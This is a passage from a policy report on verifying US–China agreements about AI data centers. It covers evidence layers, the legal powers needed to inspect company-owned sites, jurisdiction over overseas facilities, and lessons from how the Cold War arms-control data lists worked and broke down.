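| No large data center or group of chips is hidden | It separates known sites from suspicious ones |

A state that wanted to cheat would pick the claim its rival checked least well, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of evidence, each of which could cover all four claims on its own.

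The first layer uses security features inside the chips. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of each workload. Confidential computing would let a rival test the record without seeing it. Both sides would examine the test program in advance and supply encrypted data, and the program would output only a short result, such as pass or fail. Lawfare describes this as a great improvement on human inspectors, who have to see the sensitive data. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable.

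In the second layer, devices on the network cables intercept the data that chips exchange, so trusted computers can compare it with the operator's description of the workload. Technicians could add simpler versions to existing data centers, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

The third layer relies on sensors such as power meters. Trusted computers repeat random pieces of a declared training run to see whether they get the same results. Inspectors then add up the computing that all the declared workloads needed and compare it with the total implied by the power readings. If the declared workloads account for 70 percent of a site's capacity and the readings imply that 95 percent was in use, a quarter of the site's capacity went to undeclared work. Measurement error could hide small violations. At the gigawatt campus, an error of 5 percent would cover 23,000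 Blackwells, or 57,500 H100-equivalents, more than the entire older site in the example above.

The remaining layers are whistleblower programs, national intelligence and interviews with staff. They require little new technology, but depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to these layers because images reveal little about workloads.

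The technical layers all need something like a site list first. Inspectors cannot put a meter in a building they do not know about, or check the declared workloads without knowing how many chips the building holds. A list is also easier to negotiate. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns computing capacity less sensitive than information about how it is used, which includes the models and code.

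### What is ready in 2026?

Governments could set up the layers that rely on people fairly quickly. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Researchers were still working on many of the same problems in May 2026, when more than 100 met to discuss confidential computing, repeated calculations and sensors, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

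In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard. They assume that developers can train a model across many sites almost as efficiently as at one, and that methods improve rapidly. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover. Even so, they conclude that states could verify rules on data center computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. They are much less hopeful about rules for AI-enabled weapons.

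In one of their schemes, states would install simple, purpose-built devices in data centers to collect evidence about workloads. They would also build a data center and, once both sides had checked it, use its computers to analyze the evidence without letting the underlying secrets leave the facility.

| Evidence | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Locations and rough sizes of large sites | Largely available without an agreement |
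| Chip counts and types | Feasible once inspectors have access |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Power readings as a measure of computing | Meters exist, but converting their readings reliably needs more research |
| Network devices | Need development and testing against cheating |
| Security features in chips | Some chips have them, but they are probably hackable |
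| A data center that both sides have checked | States would have to build it |

A data center agreement signed in 2026 could therefore give two rivals a reasonably good chip count but little reliable evidence about workloads. Negotiators could prepare for better evidence by reserving space and power for sensors in new halls, which would cost less than retrofitting the halls later.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

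Critics and defenders of the nuclear comparison are often talking about different parts of it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Panda and McKeon also call the comparison troubled but make an exception for verification, though they note that even there nuclear experience offers no single model. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, whereas the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban works entirely by remote sensing.

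LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Site lists partly support their argument, because a government needs a complete list of its own data centers before it can give one to a rival. Most eligible data centers missed the first round of the European Union's energy reporting.

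Daley calls the comparison "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways to think about what inspectors can observe and what they might give away. But some nuclear treaties worked partly because each side accepted rough equality and knew it could not escape the other's weapons. A state that expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly has no such reason to accept limits.

Companies and campaigners who want verification technology make a stronger version of the argument. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that such technology made extraordinary nuclear cooperation possible and could let the two countries slow AI development without naive trust. Amodo works on the technology, so it has a stake in the argument. The Center for Humane Technology says rivals could not agree on nuclear limits until they could verify the number of warheads.

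The record does not fully support that. The 1972 agreement covered launchers, which satellites could already count, and inspectors began counting warheads on missiles only under START in the 1990s. Governments started with what they could check and added more intrusive methods later, which supports starting with a site list. But the warheads added to missiles in the 1970s also show how quickly a limit on the easiest thing to count can lose its value.

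Some of the confusion comes from mixing IAEA inspections with arms control, as Panda warns. A site list follows arms control, but Baker and colleagues adapted their four claims from a framework the IAEA uses. That framework suits a check on workloads, in which inspectors ask whether an operator's account of its own activity is true and complete.

### Disclosure or proof of compliance?

Daley calls reciprocal warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities. Both sides can keep developing AI, but they reduce the harm from being surprised. A list can serve that purpose even if the receiving government's estimate of capability is wrong by a factor of two. The bargain is most plausible when neither side expects a lead to last. A leader that expected to stay ahead would have little reason to join, because giving warning would lose it some of its advantage.

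If the states also agreed on a limit, what the list could prove would depend on the limit.

| Rule | What a correct and complete list proves | What else inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total AI chips | Whether the state complied | Nothing more |
| Ban on new large sites | Whether the state complied | Nothing more |
| Limit on the size of training runs | Only the most computing a run could have used | Evidence about workloads |
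| Limit on pretraining loss | Nothing | Shared test data and technical auditors |
| Required safety tests for models | Nothing, but it shows where large models could be running | Access to the models and test results |

The limits that a list can prove compliance with are also among the bluntest. A cap on chips restricts medical research and customer service as well as dangerous training. A limit on a model's loss is closer to what governments care about, but developers could manipulate the loss. Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity (a measure calculated from loss). Auditors would catch this easily, but they might need to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks.

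A cap on chips is harder to manipulate, but it limits capability less as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds a year to hold capability steady, as would the size threshold for listing, and few governments would accept such cuts. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced systems, so that states can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

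## Who opens the doors when companies own the sites?

Meters, cameras and chip counts are useful only if someone lets the inspectors in. At an army base, the government that signed the treaty can order the commander to admit them. But companies own most data centers, and a company is not a party to a treaty. A government usually needs a domestic law before it can promise a rival country access to a company's site.

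### Private land under the CFE Treaty

A CFE challenge inspection can cover farms, factories and homes as well as barracks. The United Kingdom therefore passed the *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991*, which applies once the government has agreed to an inspection request. A minister signs an authorization that describes the area and names the inspectors and the head of the escort team. The inspectors can then enter private premises in the area wherever the treaty gives them access. Occupiers can ask to see the authorization but cannot turn the inspectors away. If they try, the escorts can call the police, who may use reasonable force.

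Anyone who obstructs the inspection can be fined, as can a company director who agreed to the obstruction. The maximum fine is currently £1,000, which would not deter the owner of a gigawatt campus, so the police powers matter more. Until an inspection is over, the act also bars anyone from going to court to stop or delay it. Without that rule, an occupier could defeat a 24-hour inspection by winning a delay of a few days.

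These powers cover only challenge inspections, presumably because declared sites were military property that ministers already controlled. A data center law would have to extend these powers to listed sites.

### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) put American inspectors outside the Votkinsk factory and Soviet inspectors outside a private company's plant. The company, Hercules Corporation, made rocket motors at the plant in Magna, Utah, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors.

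| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Soviet state | Hercules |
| Banned item | SS-20 missile | Pershing II missile |
| What the plant still made | The similar SS-25, which was legal | Other rocket motors |
| Main checks | Measuring and X-raying railcars; opening up to eight missile canisters a year | Measuring large cargo as it left |
| Access to the plant itself | None | None |

At Magna, the inspectors walked the two-mile fence and watched the exits, which 400 to 500 vehicles used each week. The United States had to declare any vehicle large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II and send it out on a road past the inspectors. The inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. The two governments later reduced the length threshold to 3.25 meters.

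These limits protected most of the company's secrets, because the inspectors saw only the outside of large objects that were leaving anyway. American escorts stayed with the inspectors, and all employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and security. The general who ran the American inspection agency praised Hercules for its cooperation, though only after what Harahan calls a difficult start.

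The Americans at Votkinsk had a harder task, since an SS-20 could fit inside an SS-25's canister. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters, so the United States brought an X-ray machine that could measure the stage through the canister. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to how the machine stored data on magnetic tape, to the operating procedures and to its X-ray safety. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar. The railcar sat in the American compound until 9 March, when Soviet officials took it away and sent out two more railcars without X-rays.

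The Americans had been able to look inside the first railcar's canister, but the US secretary of state still lodged a protest. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, agreed on changes to the procedures, and had the machine running by the end of the month. A data center operator might raise the same objection to a camera or power sensor, so the two sides should agree on what each device records before anyone installs it.

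START let the United States keep monitoring Votkinsk and also monitor the Pavlograd missile plant in Ukraine. In return, it let the Soviet side monitor a plant in Promontory, Utah, owned by Thiokol, another private company. New START ended permanent monitoring at factory gates.

Inspectors looking for chips at a data center's gate would have to search employees' cars as well as vans and trucks, and employees would probably resent that more than any inspection of the data halls.

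### Chemical plants in American law

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model than the missile treaties because it covers thousands of ordinary businesses. Many chemicals used in weapons also have peaceful uses, so the convention requires governments to collect declarations from private firms and open their plants to international inspectors.

In the United States, chemical companies report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the inspection threshold depends on how dangerous a plant's chemicals are. The threshold is 100 grams a year for the most dangerous group and 200 metric tons for some common industrial chemicals. For the group in between, it is ten times the declaration threshold, so some plants must report but do not receive routine visits. A data center agreement could likewise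 list sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents but require routine inspections only for those above 100,000. However, a state could then declare false figures for its smaller sites with little risk.

When inspectors announce a visit, the company has four hours to consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the company may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If it does, the government asks a judge for a warrant, normally without the company present. BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* sets out the separate process for challenge inspections.

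| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | Declared plants above the inspection threshold | Any private facility, declared or not |
| Minimum notice to the US government | 24 to 120 hours | 12 hours |
| Warrant if the company refuses | Administrative | Criminal |
| What the government must show | The plant is covered and inspectors chose it under the rules | Probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law |
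| Time limit | 24 or 96 hours at most plants | 84 hours |

Once a judge has issued a warrant, willfully blocking the inspection is illegal. The government's escorts decide whether each request to see a room or a record is reasonable. Unless the convention requires it, inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data, or any sales data other than shipment records.

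Many plants also have a facility agreement, which sets the procedures for inspecting that site. The US government negotiates it with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends the inspectors. The company can observe the talks, comment on the draft and help its government prepare. Before the first visit, a similar agreement for a data center could settle the inspectors' route through the halls, which rooms are closed to them and the procedure for opening a rack. But a chemical company with a facility agreement can still refuse consent when inspectors arrive.

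The need for probable cause would make unlisted data centers harder to inspect. A rival that described its evidence only in general terms, to protect its sources, might not satisfy an American judge. An automatic alarm that was right only three or four times out of 44 probably would not be enough either.

A second list, covering ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines, would partly solve this problem. If American law required owners to declare these sites, inspectors could pick some at random for routine inspection, and the government would need only an administrative warrant. Inspections of sites on neither list would still have to meet the stricter standard.

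American law also lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security, although the convention gives the host no such right. Congress could easily add the same exception to a data center law, and a rival would then have to assume that the president could close any listed site to inspectors.

### Forces on another state's territory

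During the Cold War, American regiments were stationed in West Germany, so the CFE Treaty's negotiators had to decide which government was responsible for them. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, the stationing state is fully responsible for its equipment abroad, but the stationing and host states must cooperate on inspections. If a site holds only the stationing state's weapons, that state's representative leads the escort team, which normally also includes host-state officials. At a shared site, each state answers questions about its own weapons.

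The inspection quotas follow the same division. An inspection of an American regiment in Germany counts against the American quota, but a challenge inspection counts against Germany's because it covers German land. Inspectors also cannot focus disproportionately on foreign forces. If a fifth of the objects of verification in a country belong to a stationing state, at most a fifth of the declared-site inspections there may go to that state's objects.

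Some buildings belong to one state but are used by another. Inspectors may enter them only if the escort team includes a representative of the state using the building. This rule protects that state's secrets, but read literally, it also lets that state block an inspection by not sending anyone.

Only the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, but it also covered American missile sites in five Western European countries. Those countries signed a separate agreement with the United States to allow Soviet inspections on their territory. American teams met the inspectors on arrival and escorted them. The United States and China would need similar agreements with any country where their companies run listed data centers.

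### An American data center in the Gulf

American companies already have data centers in the Gulf. Transformer reported that the US company Equinix had opened its fourth site in the United Arab Emirates, and that Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to build at least three in Saudi Arabia.

Suppose an American company owns a 200-megawatt site in the Emirates with 92,000 Blackwell chips and rents 60,000 of them to a firm in Singapore that belongs to a Chinese company. Four reasonable rules would assign the rented chips to four different states. They could count toward the United States because the site's owner is American, the Emirates because the site is there, Singapore because the renter is there, or China because the renter's parent company is Chinese.

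| Rule | State that lists the 60,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Location of the chips | United Arab Emirates |
| Nationality of the chips' owner | United States |
| Address of the tenant | Singapore |
| Headquarters of the tenant's parent company | China |

American export law already uses the last rule. In November 2026 the United States began requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around chip export restrictions by renting computers in third countries. The chips in the example could therefore need a license because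 of the tenant's parent, even though neither the data center nor the tenant is in China.

A list based only on location would miss the whole site if the United States and China were the only parties. Listing by the chips' owner would put the site on the American list, but it would overstate the chips available to American companies by 60,000 and understate those available to Chinese companies by the same number. A comparison between the two would then be off by 120,000.

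The CFE rule for stationed forces is still the best starting point. The United States would list the site and all 92,000 chips, because the American owner controls the hardware and can count it. The entry would also show how many chips were rented to customers from each country. China would report the computing its companies rented abroad separately from its own chip total, to avoid counting the chips twice. The two governments could then compare their figures.

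American officials would lead the escort team, and Emirati officials would join it. Adding a representative from each tenant's country would be impractical, since a cloud data center can have customers from dozens of countries and software can move their work from rack to rack. The operator could represent the tenants instead.

Under the CFE rule, the United States would answer for a wrong chip count, even if an Emirati landlord had supplied the figure. The Emirates would be responsible for letting inspectors into the country and the building. If a tenant brought its own servers, the state where its parent company is headquartered would answer for them.

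Joint projects make the division of responsibility less clear. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project on which the Emirati company G42 is working with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The land, the chips and the computing time could each belong to a different company. Every entry for such a site should name one government as responsible for the chip count. Otherwise, the governments involved could blame each other for an error.

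### Binding owners, operators and tenants

A government would need legal power over everyone who holds part of the information or controls part of the site.

| Who | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Building owner | Provide a diagram and power records, and admit inspectors |
| Operator | Keep the chip registry, report changes and supply technical escorts |
| Tenant with its own servers | Report its chips and let inspectors check them |
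| Customer renting computing time | Identify its parent company to the operator |
| Former owner | Hand over records from before the sale |

The last duty comes from the chemical rules, and it would matter for chips that change hands several times. A landlord may have no right to open a tenant's locked cage of servers, so the duty to admit inspectors should apply directly to the tenant and also be written into the lease. Penalties should be large enough to matter to a company that earns millions of dollars a day from its chips.

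The timetable is a particular problem in the United States. CFE hosts usually have nine hours to get inspectors to a site after the inspectors name it. If a company waited the full four hours it is allowed before refusing, the government would have only five left to find a judge, obtain a warrant and bring the inspectors to the site. New START's 24-hour limit is more realistic, but its freeze on moving weapons began within an hour, long before the company would have to reply. A data center law would need to ban the removal of chips as soon as the company received notice, whether or not it had consented.

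Companies would also have to answer questions quickly. The chemical rules give them five working days to supply information when another country asks about a possible violation, which would be too slow for a government that had promised its rival an explanation within 48 hours.

A data center law would have to permit some disclosures as well as require them. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export, even inside the United States. The chemical rules bar companies from revealing certain military technology to inspectors without government approval. The data center law could authorize in advance whatever inspectors needed to see, such as chip labels and sample servers, so that a technician who opened a rack for a Chinese inspector would not break the law.

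An American warrant has no force in Abu Dhabi, so inspecting overseas sites would require either the host state's own law or conditions attached to the chips. Export licenses already carry such conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes a 2026 rule under which exporters must list intended remote users in certain countries, including China, and describe how the chips' recipient checks its customers. Future licenses could require the recipient to admit inspectors, but that would not bind companies whose chips had already arrived.

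The United States has used this kind of leverage in the Emirates. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, one condition was that G42 end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology companies. The New Lines Institute suggests making chip trackers part of the rules between the two countries and using the Emirates' export control system to prevent unauthorized transfers. A local inspection law would be firmer than either, because it could also cover sites with chips from other countries.

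### What would companies object to?

Cloud companies would probably worry first about their customers. Contracts often require a company to keep a customer's identity and computing use secret, and a bank or a defense contractor might move its work elsewhere if a foreign government could learn about it. A legal duty to report would protect the company from a lawsuit but would not reassure the customer. The company could instead give names only to its own government, which would pass on totals by country. Inspectors would then have to trust that government's account of who the customers were, so this arrangement would work better for counting chips than for checking who uses them.

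Choosing inspectors raises the same difficulty. At Votkinsk, up to 23 of the 30 American inspectors worked for a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft, which ran the equipment under contract. A data center agreement could let the host strike competitors' engineers from the list of inspectors, and could also bar inspectors from working for an AI company for a year or two afterward.

An ordinary inspection should cost little in downtime, because reading labels does not stop a server. If inspectors had five racks shut down for four hours, the operator would lose about $4,300 in rental on 360 Blackwell chips, at $3 per chip per hour. The loss would be larger if those racks belonged to a training run. Stopping a building with 49,000 chips for half an hour would cost about $74,000, although an operator with spare racks could move the work first. Chemical companies must report their inspection costs to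 BIS within 90 days, including the cost of any shutdown. A data center law could also reimburse operators for these costs, which would be cheap compared with a lawsuit over access.

Theft of a model would be far more expensive. A leading model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train, yet its parameters can fit on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who count chips don't need to connect anything to a server, so the host could forbid them to bring electronics into the halls and supply any camera they needed. Escorts would also have to watch for devices left behind, since one could do more damage than anything an inspector saw.

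Companies would have stronger grounds to object to permanent monitoring equipment, because it would stay in the building when no inspector or escort was watching it. The operator could keep the equipment off the networks that carry model data, and its engineers could examine a randomly chosen duplicate of each device before installation. If the inspecting state wanted to update the software, both sides would have to repeat the check.

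## How well did the lists work, and why did they break down?

Inspection laws, escorts and hardware checks help only while both governments want an agreement to work. The five military agreements produced a lot of mostly accurate data, but by 2026 the United States and Russia no longer exchanged lists or flights under any of them.

A list can fail because it has false or missing entries, because its rules no longer fit the armies they cover, or because a government stops cooperating for political reasons. Inspectors can catch false entries and negotiators can rewrite old rules, but neither can do much about a government that has decided to leave the treaty. Two rivals considering a data center list therefore need to know which of these problems ended the military lists.

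### The record in numbers

| Agreement | Years of full operation | Recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | 1992–2007 | More than 5,500 inspections and 72,000 weapons eliminated |
| START | 1994–2009 | About 600 American inspections |
| New START | 2011–2020 | 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications |
| Vienna Document | 1990–2022 | Usually a hundred or more inspections and evaluation visits a year |
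| Open Skies Treaty | 2002–2020 | About 1,500 flights |

The CFE totals come from Simonet's *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (2025) and cover 20 years, so they include some activity after Russia stopped taking part. In 2006 NATO members reported more than 5,000 inspections, but another NATO text with the same equipment totals gives just over 3,500.

The 2006 statement says that the weapons inspectors counted at declared sites matched the lists "almost without exception". NATO governments were complaining about Russian compliance in the same document, so this is good evidence that the lists were correct. It is much weaker evidence that they were complete.

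States also used their right to inspect unlisted places. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams led 116 inspections of declared sites and 16 challenge inspections from July 1992 to March 1996. They also watched other states destroy or convert weapons 142 times. The treaty did not cause all the reductions, because armies were shrinking anyway. The United States cut its treaty-limited weapons in Europe by 63 percent in those years, partly because it had sent forces to the Gulf War and no longer faced a Soviet threat.

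The nuclear treaties did well too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) cites a State Department finding that Russia kept within START's central limits for all 15 years. An earlier American report had described many unresolved disputes, but most were about how to carry out the inspection rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in New START's first 11 months. In that time, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia carried out 17.

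### The Soviet list of November 1990

The most serious dispute over a list began before CFE inspections had started. Delegates exchanged data books in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before the signing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials soon told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 weapons too low.

Most of the missing weapons had left the treaty area. Between July 1988 and November 1990, the Soviet Union reduced its tanks, artillery and armored vehicles there from 141,780 to 63,870. It scrapped, exported or converted some of them, but moved most of the rest east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply. *The CFE Treaty* (Lowenthal 1992) puts the number moved at about 57,000. The move was legal because nobody had signed the treaty yet. The Soviet Union had also sent the United States figures on the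 move in October.

In January 1991 American intelligence estimated the discrepancy at only 2,000 to 3,000 items. The Soviet list had therefore been much closer to the truth than the earlier American estimate. Lowenthal points out another American mistake. After the Warsaw Pact collapsed, the United States learned that three of the Pact's members had SS-23 missiles that American intelligence had apparently known nothing about. A government that finds a gap between a rival's list and its own estimate should therefore check the estimate before accusing the rival.

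The move still defeated part of the treaty's purpose by helping to reduce the number of Soviet weapons due for destruction or conversion from 74,000 to fewer than 19,000. In June 1991, Moscow promised in its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. Other states could not send inspectors, but the Soviet Union would leave enough evidence in the open for satellites to see.

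Russia inherited the promise and fell far behind. The Federation of American Scientists reports that six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general told the other parties that the work cost too much and that rain and neglect had ruined the weapons anyway. The parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia finished by mid-2003, seven and a half years after the original deadline. A state could try something similar with AI chips by shipping them to a country outside the agreement before signing it.

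The Soviet Union had also transferred three motor rifle divisions from the army to the navy, created a new coastal defense force, and argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. Even after Moscow corrected its list, almost 5,500 weapons remained uncounted, including armored vehicles that guarded nuclear missiles and the weapons of these naval units. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading, and the US secretary of state, James Baker, told his Soviet counterpart that only one country had changed the rules.

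The settlement of June 1991 let both sides keep their legal positions. The US government's analysis, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, explains the terms:

- The naval units kept 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, but could not add more.
- The Soviet Union would remove the same numbers from its other forces in the treaty area, mostly by destroying or converting weapons.
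- Other states could inspect the naval units only by challenge.
- The missile forces could keep up to 1,701 armored personnel carriers outside the overall limit.

American negotiators accepted the last exemption partly because they wanted someone to guard Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became unstable. The Soviet Union had to destroy or convert half of the 933 tanks inside the treaty area, or 466.5 tanks. The two delegations discussed the half tank, and the Soviet side called it absurd and agreed to 467.

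The number of objects of verification was harder to settle. American officials had expected more than 1,900 on the Soviet list and found fewer than half as many, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22 Nations Sign Pact to Slash Europe Arsenals* (1990). At the 10 percent rate that applied for most of the treaty's first years, 1,900 objects would have meant 190 inspections a year, and half as many would have meant 95. Soviet diplomats said that units which had sent their weapons away no longer counted, which was true under the rules if those units had no weapons left.

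Moscow succeeded in keeping naval units off the count. But in December 1991 Bush reported to Congress that the Soviet Union's failure to list all its objects was a violation, and the treaty's Joint Consultative Group was still discussing the data in September 1992. In 2006 NATO members were still complaining that some states did not properly report where all their objects were. The parties continued with an imperfect count because they still had enough inspections to check most of what mattered.

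The other governments had unusual leverage in 1991 because they had seen the list before they ratified the treaty. Baker announced in February that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate until Moscow changed its position. After the settlement, the Senate approved it by 90 votes to 4. If the first lists had come after ratification, the United States would have had to threaten to leave a working treaty.

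### Weapons nobody could account for

Later gaps were smaller but lasted longer. In 2006 NATO members listed several:

- Armed groups or breakaway authorities held treaty-limited weapons that no government controlled.
- Inspectors could not enter some regions.
- One party had reportedly transferred weapons to another between 1994 and 1996, and nobody had accounted for them.
- Some states had not reported changes of 10 percent or more in a unit's holdings.

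A government that has lost control of a region cannot accurately count the tanks there. The parties never found a good solution to this problem, though too few tanks were involved to upset the balance between Russia and NATO. The problem would be less common with AI chips, because a gigawatt campus needs a working power grid and regular deliveries. Smuggled chips would be a closer equivalent, since a government may not know where they are either.

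### Rules that armies outgrew

The CFE Treaty's flank limits, which capped forces in the far north and south of the treaty area, were set before the Soviet collapse. Russia inherited them, and they let it keep only about a tenth of its total allowance in active units there. War and instability in the Caucasus soon made its generals want more forces there. In 1993 Russia's defense minister demanded changes to the limits, and his general staff wanted to exempt 400 tanks, 2,420 armored vehicles and 820 artillery pieces to equip another division.

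The parties relaxed the flank limits in 1996, but Russia exceeded the new ones too. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, Russia stayed within its overall limits and repeatedly called the excess on the flanks temporary. It was not hiding the tanks, so better inspections would not have solved the problem.

The treaty's two-bloc design became outdated even sooner. It balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991, and by 2004 Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and both successors of Czechoslovakia had joined NATO. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty with a ceiling for each country, and Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia did so. The adapted treaty never took effect, so the parties had to keep using the rules they had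 all agreed to replace.

The Vienna Document had a similar problem with exercises. States had to give notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers to those with at least 13,000. They did not have to give advance notice of snap exercises, which are called without warning to the participating troops. Russia and Belarus also knew that they could avoid the observer requirement by announcing fewer than 13,000 troops. Before the Zapad exercise of 2017, they announced a total of 12,700. Western governments believed the real number was several times higher.

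### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

The Open Skies Treaty had no list to falsify, so the disputes concerned where planes could fly. From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers. Russia said a Polish flight had zigzagged over the region and disrupted civil air traffic. Under the limit, a single flight could not cover the whole region, which is about 15,000 square kilometers. Even the treaty's radar, which covered a strip 25 kilometers wide, could reach at most 12,500 square kilometers, and the cameras covered a narrower strip. The United States called the limit a violation and restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in return.

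Russia also kept planes at least 10 kilometers from its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that broke away from Georgia. The treaty requires that distance from the border of a state outside the treaty, and Russia had recognized both regions as independent in 2008. Almost every other member considered them part of Georgia, which belongs to the treaty, so accepting Russia's rule would have implied accepting the new borders.

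Georgia stopped admitting Russian flights under the Open Skies Treaty in 2012. In 2018 the quarrel blocked agreement on the yearly quotas, and regular flights stopped for all members that year, even though the treaty has a fallback for such deadlocks. The quarrel was over a strip along the border that made up a tiny part of Russia, and it arose because the two countries disagreed about who owned the land on the other side.

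### Questions before the invasion of Ukraine

In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to request an explanation from Russia, which let the deadline for a reply pass and then skipped the emergency meeting. Russia had also skipped the meeting in April 2021, when Ukraine used the same procedure as Russian troops massed nearby. In public, Russian officials said that the troops were on exercises and that Russia planned no attack.

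Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania put similar questions to Belarus, where Russian forces had arrived for a joint exercise. Belarus did reply, but the three governments found the reply inadequate. On 14 February the Belarusian defense minister assured his Ukrainian counterpart that there was no threat from Belarus. Ten days later, Russian troops crossed from Belarus into Ukraine on their way to Kyiv.

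The procedure showed that Russia would not explain why its troops were there, but it did not delay the invasion. Governments could already see the troops in commercial satellite photographs taken over several months. A refusal to answer is some evidence for a state deciding whether to prepare for an attack, but by then the United States had already warned publicly that one could come at any time.

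### How cooperation ended

The CFE Treaty took 16 years to break down. In June 2007 the parties held an emergency conference at Russia's request, which ended without a joint statement. The chief Russian delegate said that Moscow's proposals had met with "fine, polite, elegant lip service", according to the Hudson Institute. Russia suspended its participation that December and stopped providing data and allowing inspections on its territory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* lists Russia's complaints, including NATO's failure to ratify the adapted treaty, the exclusion of the Baltic states and inspections that Moscow considered too intrusive.

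NATO says Russia's suspension had no legal basis. NATO members kept sending Russia their own data for almost four years, until late 2011. According to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023), Russia announced in 2015 that it would no longer attend the Joint Consultative Group, and it left the treaty on 7 November 2023.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in early 2021, but inspections never resumed. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, six months into the war in Ukraine, Russia used the treaty's provision for temporary exemptions to withdraw all its sites from inspection. It said that Western sanctions and closed airspace would keep its own inspectors from reaching American bases.

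In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach for refusing inspections. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February, blaming Western support for Ukraine, and the United States stopped sending its own data and notifications later that year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that even then the State Department had not found a material breach of the central limits. In later reports the department said that Russia might at times have slightly exceeded the warhead limit. Inspections and fresh data could have helped settle whether it had.

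The treaty was in force for 15 years, but inspections took place only in the first nine. It expired in February 2026, and no talks on a successor have begun. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border among its reasons. It left on 22 November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share their images with the United States. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left on 18 December 2021. In 2023, Russia also stopped supplying its yearly data under the Vienna Document, while most other participating states continued to exchange theirs.

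### Which failure was decisive?

| Agreement | False or missing entries | Outgrown rules | Political rupture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | Serious in 1990, mostly settled | Serious from 1993 | Ended Russian participation |
| START | Minor | Some, fixed in New START | None; it expired on schedule |
| New START | None that broke the central limits, by the US finding of 2023 | Minor | Ended inspections and data |
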